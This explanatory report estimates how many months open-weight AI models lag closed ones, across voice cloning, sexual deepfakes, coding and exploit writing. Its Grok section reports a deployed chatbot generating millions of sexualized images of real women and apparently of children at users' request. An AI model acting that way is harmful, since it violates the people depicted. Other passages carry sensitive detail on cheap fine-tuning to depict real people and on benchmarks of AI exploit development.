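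Fraud statistics don't show how often criminals use cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but that total includes scams that used fake emails, text messages or callers' own voices. Changes in the total therefore don't show whether cloning is becoming more common. A victim who heard what sounded like a frightened grandchild on a bad line may not know whether the voice was computer-generated or an actor's, and many victims never report the crime.

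## Image generation and sexual deepfakes

Face swaps alter existing pictures, whereas text-to-image models generate new ones from written descriptions. Later models can also edit photographs or generate videos. OpenAI was the first to demonstrate several of these abilities and restricted access each time, so the dates of the open models that followed suggest how long such restrictions can delay wide access. The best-documented misuse is making sexual images of real people without their consent.

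### From DALL-E to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced DALL-E, which generated images from captions, in January 2021 but did not release the weights. That May, researchers at Tsinghua University described CogView, an open model that scored slightly better on a standard automated measure of image quality but was designed for data-center chips. By April 2022, a German university group had published a model that beat both and could run on a gaming graphics card. The diffusion lag for DALL-E was therefore at most 15 months.

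On 6 April 2022, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which produced far more realistic pictures. At first, only a limited number of trusted users could try it. From 18 May, OpenAI added up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). A paid beta in July let in over a million more, according to a later OpenAI timeline (2022). SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the waiting list ended on 28 September.

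OpenAI also limited what those users could make. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data so that the model learned less about them. The service rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for the likenesses of public figures, according to *DALL·E now available in beta*.

The start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion much more openly. In August 2022, it gave the model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described it as similar in function to DALL-E 2 but without the filters. Less than two weeks later, on 22 August, Stability AI let everyone download it. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) noted that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

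Stable Diffusion, an open equivalent, arrived 138 days, or about four and a half months, after DALL-E 2. It ran on consumer hardware from the day of its release, so the diffusion lag and the catch-up lag are the same here. DALL-E 2's waiting list continued for another five weeks, even though anyone with a gaming computer could already use Stable Diffusion instead.

OpenAI's restrictions probably did not cause much of that delay. Stable Diffusion grew out of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, a paper that appeared in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. Two of the paper's researchers led the Stable Diffusion project, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. So they were already working on the capability before OpenAI showed DALL-E 2.

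Many users found DALL-E 2 better than Stable Diffusion at following complicated descriptions. But Stable Diffusion, the open model, was better at making sexual images of real people from the start, because OpenAI had worked to keep that ability out of DALL-E 2. Stability AI later removed most sexual pictures from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, but people kept using the older versions. More than two years later, version 1.5 still had over three million downloads a month on one site, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

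### Why it could run on a gaming card

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models, a name that has nothing to do with the diffusion lag. To train one, developers take a picture *x*<sub>0</sub> and mix in random noise *ε*:

*x*<sub>t</sub> = √*a*<sub>t</sub> · *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>) · *ε*

The number *a*<sub>t</sub> falls from almost one to almost zero as the step *t* increases, so the picture disappears into the noise. The network learns to estimate *ε* from the noisy picture, the step and the caption. To create a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network estimates, guided by the user's text. This takes dozens of passes through the network, so the amount of computation in each pass matters a great deal.

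*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) reduced the computation needed by running the diffusion model on compressed pictures instead of pixels. An autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and decoder like those used for face swapping, first learns to compress pictures into a small grid of numbers called a latent representation. A Stable Diffusion picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours contains 786,432 numbers, while its latent version has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384. Each pass of the diffusion model therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers, and the decoder produces the full picture only once, at the end.

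Stable Diffusion was also fairly small, with about a billion parameters taking up around two gigabytes at reduced precision. Before its release, The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* reported an expected requirement of 5.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, and PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* reported that a gaming card, the RTX 3080, would be enough. Some Apple laptops could run it too, but took minutes per picture instead of seconds.

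### Adding a particular person

A general image model can draw a famous actor because its training data included many captioned pictures of that actor. It has no information about most private individuals, but fine-tuning can supply that information.

Google researchers published a method called DreamBooth in August 2022, three days after the release of Stable Diffusion. It needs only three to five pictures of a subject, such as a particular dog. Training links those pictures to a rare word, which the user can then put into any description. Training on so few pictures could easily distort how the model draws other dogs, so the training set also includes pictures of dogs that the model generated itself. Google demonstrated DreamBooth on a closed model and published no code, but within weeks outside programmers had a version working on Stable Diffusion.

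DreamBooth changes the whole network, so each new subject requires another file of several gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers had introduced for language models in 2021, avoids this. It leaves each original table of weights *W* unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow tables *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 768-by-768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. If *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, together they contain 6,144, about 1% as many. Training therefore needs less memory, and the correction fits in a small file that people can share and add to their own copy of the model. By December 2022, LoRA also worked with Stable Diffusion.

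Artists use the same techniques to keep a style or character consistent. The techniques also made it cheap to produce a model that generates images of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues found many such models whose makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, and a video tutorial that advertised a training time of 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They concluded that a consumer laptop was enough, which seems optimistic because few laptops then had that much graphics memory. But an individual could buy a desktop card with enough memory, or rent one for a few dollars.

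### Image editors and video

Editing a photograph by typing an instruction began as an open capability. InstructPix2Pix, an academic model built on Stable Diffusion, could do it by January 2023, though it often changed parts of the picture the user wanted to keep. OpenAI published examples with much better results alongside its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and added the feature to ChatGPT in March 2025. In August 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of Qwen-Image-Edit and reported that it beat OpenAI's model on an editing test, 7.56 to 7.53 out of 10. An AI model scores that test, so the small difference means little, but the results suggest that the two models were close. The lag was 15 months from OpenAI's first examples and five months from the ChatGPT release.

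Video generation took a similar time to spread. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute and opened it to paying customers that December. Six days before the launch, the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of HunyuanVideo, which made clips of about five seconds but needed a data-center chip. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 followed in February 2025, with a small version that needed only about eight gigabytes of graphics memory. A year after OpenAI's demonstration, individuals could make short, fairly realistic clips at home. They could not make minute-long clips like those OpenAI had shown, but Sora's customers were also limited to 20 seconds at first.

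| First demonstration | Open equivalent | On a gaming computer | Diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E, January 2021 | CogView, mid-2021 | By April 2022 | At most 15 months |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | August 2022 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4o image editing, May 2024 | Qwen-Image-Edit, August 2025 | August 2025, in compressed form | 15 months |
| Sora, February 2024 | HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | Wan 2.1, February 2025 | 12 months, for short clips |

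Open models gained two more functions in January 2026. The Israeli company Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2, which generates video and matching sound together. Google had introduced the same function in its closed Veo 3 model less than eight months earlier. Black Forest Labs, founded by creators of Stable Diffusion, released a four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 that both generates and edits pictures on a gaming graphics card.

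Open models can reproduce what closed systems do more easily than they can match the quality of the best one. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (March 2026) put open models several months behind commercial ones, with the gap narrowing. But that estimate comes from AISI's index of mostly academic benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about image and video generation.

### DeepNude and the sharing of deepfake models

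Tools for making sexual deepfakes preceded general image generators. In June 2019, an anonymous developer released DeepNude, a desktop program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The developer had started from publicly available academic code. The developer withdrew the program within about a day of press coverage, but buyers already had copies, and others soon posted versions online. In October 2020, the detection company Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, reported that a messaging-service bot running on a copy of DeepNude had produced fake nudes of at least 104,852 women, most of them private individuals.

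General image models later provided much better tools for this abuse. Hawkins and colleagues measured part of the change on two large sites where people share AI models. On one, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", a label used almost entirely for models that produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. These models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since November 2022, and 80% of them were LoRAs.

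They then hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on both sites. Flux is a newer open model from Black Forest Labs. About 2,080 of the variants depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women. One site hosted roughly nine in ten of these variants, so one host's rules and enforcement can make a large difference.

These figures do not measure how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, and a downloaded model may be used to make thousands of images or none. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and fewer than 1% as "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to omit such tags. The figures also exclude privately shared models.

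Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 that December. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better image quality and to cheaper fine-tuning. Image quality probably mattered more, since people had already been using LoRA with Stable Diffusion for well over a year. If so, each improvement in open models can increase misuse again, even when the technique for adding a person stays the same.

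The people depicted were still mostly famous. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 46 depicted people from film and television and 25 depicted musicians. But one model on the site depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, though one had uploaded 975.

### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The IWF is a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed. Its count covers only realistic still images that meet the British legal definition, under which an AI-generated image is as illegal as a photograph.

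Growth was less steady than the comparison suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos combined for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of images apparently fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again. Even so, the half-year figure for 2026 is well above the 2024 rate.

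Videos increased much more abruptly, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Japan Times reported 1,286 in the first half of 2025, against two in the same period of 2024, so the rise came within months of the first capable open video models. Another reason to connect the two is that, according to Internet Watch Foundation analysts, offenders prefer to run open models on their own machines because they fear a company could trace their use of an online service. Some of their forums ban members who try online services.

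These counts depend on what analysts can find. The IWF cannot see most private or encrypted sharing, and a single web page may hold hundreds of items, so a change of a few per cent means little. An increase from 13 videos to more than 3,000 is harder to explain by better searching.

In the first half of 2026, a British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports from children who suspected the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software instead of AI.

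### Mass misuse through a closed service

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just gained a feature for altering pictures on the site (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Users could make requests in public, and Grok's account posted the results for everyone to see.

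Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the 4.4 million images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

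The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated about three million from a random sample of 20,000 images. The figure covered 11 days instead of nine, included men and children, and counted people in swimwear or underwear. A third analysis supports the lower figure for women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, or about 43% of all the images.

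Some of these pictures may show invented people or users who asked for images of themselves, so the totals are not counts of victims. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain than its overall figure. It is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could shift it by about 20% either way, and judging age from a picture adds more error.

Anyone determined to make such images could already have done so with tools that had existed for years. Grok reduced the effort required and increased the size of the audience. Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's users needed no graphics card, model file or separate website, and they could send the result straight to the person it depicted.

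Because Grok is a closed model, X could also reduce the abuse quickly. On 8 January it limited image generation on the site to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. But users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

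## Text and code models

The language models behind chatbots also write computer code, so they can help build malware. Early ones cost far more to train than image generators and were too large to run on gaming computers, so open copies took longer to appear. It took people even longer to get a downloadable model running at home.

### Replicating GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages the year before. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API. In the Rethink Priorities case studies of how similar models spread, Ben Cottier counted GPT-3 as replicated once another developer had trained the same design from scratch and come within 2% of its benchmark results. Meta's OPT-175B was the first to meet this standard, after 23 months, and *OPT* (2022) describes it as comparable to GPT-3. Cottier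 estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights with Meta's approval.

Money and skill caused most of the delay. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. Meta's corresponding costs were about $1.7 million and $6 million, partly because it had newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient. Most of the ideas were public, and collecting the raw training text would have cost only about $660,000. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built a comparable model on its own in those two years. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed to replicate GPT-3.

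From July 2022, anyone could download BLOOM, another model of similar size. But that November, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model immediately available to everyone was indisputably better than GPT-3. The open equivalent was LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023. According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth of the size, because Meta had trained it on much more text. The weights leaked, and by mid-March a free program called llama.cpp could run a compressed copy on a laptop.

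The diffusion lag for GPT-3 was therefore about 33 months. The leak shortened it by only a few months, because several companies openly released models of similar quality that spring and summer.

### Codex and the HumanEval test

In July 2021, OpenAI published a paper on Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public code. The paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For each problem, the model writes code from a description of what it should do, and automatic tests check the result. The usual score is the percentage of problems a model solves in one attempt. GPT-3 scored 0%, and the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex scored 28.8%.

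The software company Salesforce released the weights of CodeGen in March 2022. Its largest Python version, with 16 billion parameters, scored 29.3%. With 100 attempts at each problem, CodeGen solved 75.0% and Codex 72.3%. An open equivalent of Codex therefore arrived in eight months. At ordinary precision, the 16-billion-parameter model needed about 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than any gaming card then had. By August 2022, a free program called FauxPilot could split the model across two gaming cards and run it as a private substitute for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant built on Codex. The diffusion lag was therefore 13 months.

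A difference of a few problems would have changed the answer a great deal. The version of Codex behind early releases of Copilot scored 33.5%, solving about eight more of the 164 problems. No open model matched that until StarCoder, from a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored 33.6% in May 2023. That was almost two years after Copilot's first preview.

| Closed model | HumanEval score | Open model that matched it | HumanEval score | Catch-up lag |
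|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, July 2021 | 28.8% | CodeGen, March 2022 | 29.3% | 8 months |
| Codex in early Copilot, mid-2021 | 33.5% | StarCoder, May 2023 | 33.6% | Almost 2 years |
| Larger Codex, March 2022 | About 47% | WizardCoder, June 2023 | 57.3% | 15 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 67.0% | Fine-tuned Code Llama, August 2023 | 67.6% to 73.2% | 5 months |

WizardCoder was StarCoder trained further on exercises that an OpenAI model had generated, a form of distillation. Meta's Code Llama followed in August 2023 and scored up to 53.7%. Within two days, other developers had fine-tuned it and reported scores above OpenAI's published score for GPT-4.

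Those developers had not really caught up with GPT-4 in five months. OpenAI had kept improving the model, and WizardCoder's developers measured the then-current version at 82% on HumanEval. The test's problems and solutions had also been public for two years, so they could have been in the training data of any newer model. On a broader set of tests, Epoch AI found that open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4.

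### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

The best models eventually solved nearly all of HumanEval, so it could no longer be used to distinguish between them. The same has happened to other benchmarks, so a comparison covering several years has to combine many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, their results show both how hard each test is and how capable each model is.

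Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

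An eight-point gap between two models can produce a large or small difference in their scores, depending on the test. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, has a slope *a* of 0.08. A model four points above its difficulty should score about 58%, and a model four points below should score about 42%. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, models four points above and below the test's difficulty would score about 70% and 30%.

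In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open models took to match each score reached by the best closed models. The lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI reported it as about three months. The gap had sometimes closed completely, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

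The May 2026 estimate of four months used a different calculation. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the two models as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

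The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on how it is measured. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.00 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.45 on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 therefore matched the closed frontier of five months earlier, just before Gemini 3 Pro came out. The gap is eight and a half months if it is measured from GPT-5's release. It is just over four months if the difference of less than two points from Gemini 3 Pro is treated as noise, because Google's model held the lead until 11 December.

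The score gap suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models trailed by an average of eight points in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace, gaining eight points takes about seven months. The four-month figure is shorter mainly because it resolves uncertainty in favor of open models.

Epoch AI published both averages before it changed the statistical model behind the index on 4 November 2026, as listed in its *Our latest work*. Recalculating them with the new model could change either slightly.

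### Why other estimates are longer

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark. Developers may train their models on these questions by accident, or deliberately train them on very similar ones to get a better score. The makers of private benchmarks keep their questions secret to prevent this.

A 2026 analysis of nine public and eight private benchmarks found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. The analysis divided each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model reaching each step and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1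 and then grew.

The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. The first model to pass a step may also have been lucky, which favours closed models if testers try more of them. OpenAI has had access to some questions in one private mathematics test, which could have helped its models. These problems could explain part of the difference, but are unlikely to explain why the private lag is almost double the public one. Epoch AI also lists open models' weaker results on private tests as a reason its own figure may be too low.

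WeirdML is the private test most relevant to coding. A model writes a program to solve each of 19 machine-learning tasks and gets up to five tries per run. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, counting from June 2023, with the first version of GPT-4 that could take the test. The lag was 16 months if counted from GPT-4's original release in March 2023 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on other tests in 4.3 months but never did on WeirdML, and no open model had done so eleven months after o1-preview's release.

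Estimates for the same model can differ just as much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on tests in five subject areas (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives shorter estimates, using a composite score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

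| Open model | Source of the comparison | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | The frontier as a whole | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Some of the disagreement is about which gap to estimate. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best closed model was at the level of today's best open model. All the 2026 estimates above are of this gap. A developer deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know the forward-looking gap, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. Nobody can measure that until an open model gets there. The backward-looking gap underestimates it if open models are falling further behind and overestimates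 it if they are catching up.

Epoch AI's October 2025 average also leaves out the gaps that open models had not yet closed.

None of the estimates includes closed models that are still internal, as GPT-4 was for about six months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a delay of about 114 days before the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, assuming that the related Mythos model finished training in mid-February. Open models are therefore several months further behind the leading companies' private models than the estimates show. This makes no difference to an attacker choosing among public tools, but it gives the companies more time to prepare.

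### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast with each generation. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The lag was about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 for o1-preview and 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of reliable AI agents. They ran most of the tests themselves and chose benchmarks suited to each era.

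Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the end date of the earliest is doubtful. That case ends with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but the French company Mistral had reported in December 2023 that its open model Mixtral matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. Using Mixtral's date would shorten the lag from 17 months to about nine, so the lag would have barely changed between the first two eras. The analysis of public and private benchmarks also found that the gap grew after January 2025 rather than steadily halving.

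Their figures for 2026 are more useful because the tests include long coding tasks like those people now give AI agents. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six months, the same lag that CAISI found. But test scores don't always match how useful a model is in daily work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought the benchmarks overstated the model's ability, and guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

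### Fitting a model on a gaming card

The best open models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as K2.6, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to about half a byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 17 top gaming graphics cards.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far behind the frontier a person with one such card would be. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on the card. A card has to hold the compressed weights, a working memory that grows with the length of the text, and about two gigabytes of other data. On a card with 24 gigabytes, this leaves room for about 27 billion parameters. On Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500, the limit is about 40 billion.

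Epoch AI then measured how far the best models within these limits lagged behind the best models of any size. The average lag was 7.4 months on a test of graduate-level science questions, 7.3 on a broad test of knowledge and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On the Artificial Analysis index, for instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that fits on one card scored 53 the following July.

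The longer LM Arena figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. These figures also overstate what a home computer can do on long tasks. Epoch AI assumed a text of about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, but some reasoning models average 20,000 per answer. At that length, the working memory grows from about six gigabytes to 15, and the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 shrinks from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

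Epoch AI's four measures don't include a coding test, but other results suggest a similar lag for fairly short programming jobs. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. In July 2025, Mistral's Devstral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and can run on a single gaming card, solved 53.6%. The lag was just under nine months, although the two companies ran the test with different software and the problems were public.

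Coding agents, which work through a job in many steps and run their own programs, need more memory and demand more of the model. In a 2026 talk posted by AI Engineer, a developer who promotes local AI recalled that a year earlier, running an open model successfully in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took at least four older gaming cards or one professional card. By the time of the talk, one gaming card could run something better. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was six months behind GPT-5.2, that would put GPT-5.2's ability on a gaming card about two years after its release. This is one enthusiast's forecast, and the true figure could well be longer.

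### The lag for ordinary coding

The best estimate in late 2026 is that downloadable models lag the frontier by about six months. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the long coding tasks used by Cloutier and colleagues, and Epoch AI's stricter rule all support this estimate. A lag of four months is plausible for work that resembles the public tests. Eight to ten months is more likely for unfamiliar problems, and results on WeirdML show that the lag can exceed a year.

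Epoch AI has not updated its general figure since May, but the lags it has since measured for particular skills are no shorter. In September 2026, it found that open models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and in October it found that they trailed by six to seven months on cybersecurity.

The lag for a model that runs on one gaming card is about nine to twelve months for short programming jobs, and probably closer to two years for the long, many-step work that the newest coding agents do. People who can't wait that long can rent data-center chips by the hour or pay a hosting company to run a large open model. But a hosting company can refuse requests and close accounts, so the longer lag still matters for someone who wants to avoid any supervision.

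## AI that writes software exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never permitted. Exploits are hard to write, and in 2026 exploit writing became the misuse capability for which the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones was best measured. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, two research groups, a security firm and the models' developers compared the two kinds of model, often within weeks of a release. Most of their estimates put the lag at four to seven months, and much of the variation comes from testing different parts of an attack.

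### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery from exploit development. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, for instance by reading a program's source code for mistakes. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into something an intruder can use, such as a way to crash the program or run other code on the machine. An attacker needs both skills, and breaking into a company usually also takes persistence, because the attacker has to follow a plan across many computers and recover when a step fails.

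The most widely used test of exploit development is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The test software runs the model's code and awards up to 16 points for each flaw. Arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, earns all 16. A crash earns a few points, so a model can get a respectable score without completing any exploits.

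CyberGym, another common test, uses 1,507 past flaws in many programs. According to Epoch AI, the model gets a description of each flaw and only has to cause a crash, although news reports often describe CyberGym as a test of finding flaws. Causing a crash from a description is easier than finding a flaw from scratch and much easier than writing a full exploit. Epoch AI also considers the test nearly saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its imperfect questions allow.

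### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They work for Anthropic, but outside evidence also supports a large advance.

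Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into the Cyber ECI, an index that works much like its general Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

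Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI traced this partly to results from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Anthropic had also lacked a hard enough public exploit test when it launched Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, appeared in the following weeks.

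It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a breakthrough at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at discovery mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

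Open models may therefore have had only a small gap to close in finding flaws. In two outside tests in June, by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, the open model GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at this task, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Exploit development is the better place to look for a lag between closed and open models, because closed models had a clear lead there.

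### GLM-5.2: four months behind, or seven

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. AISI tested it on 70 fairly narrow tasks. A technically minded person with little security training could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. The model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

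AISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 could carry out a long attack alone. The test used a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI gives this result less weight than the results from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks, and they contain no defenders or alarms.

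AISI's overall estimate of the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap narrowed on these tests, but GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the April jump. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat that jump.

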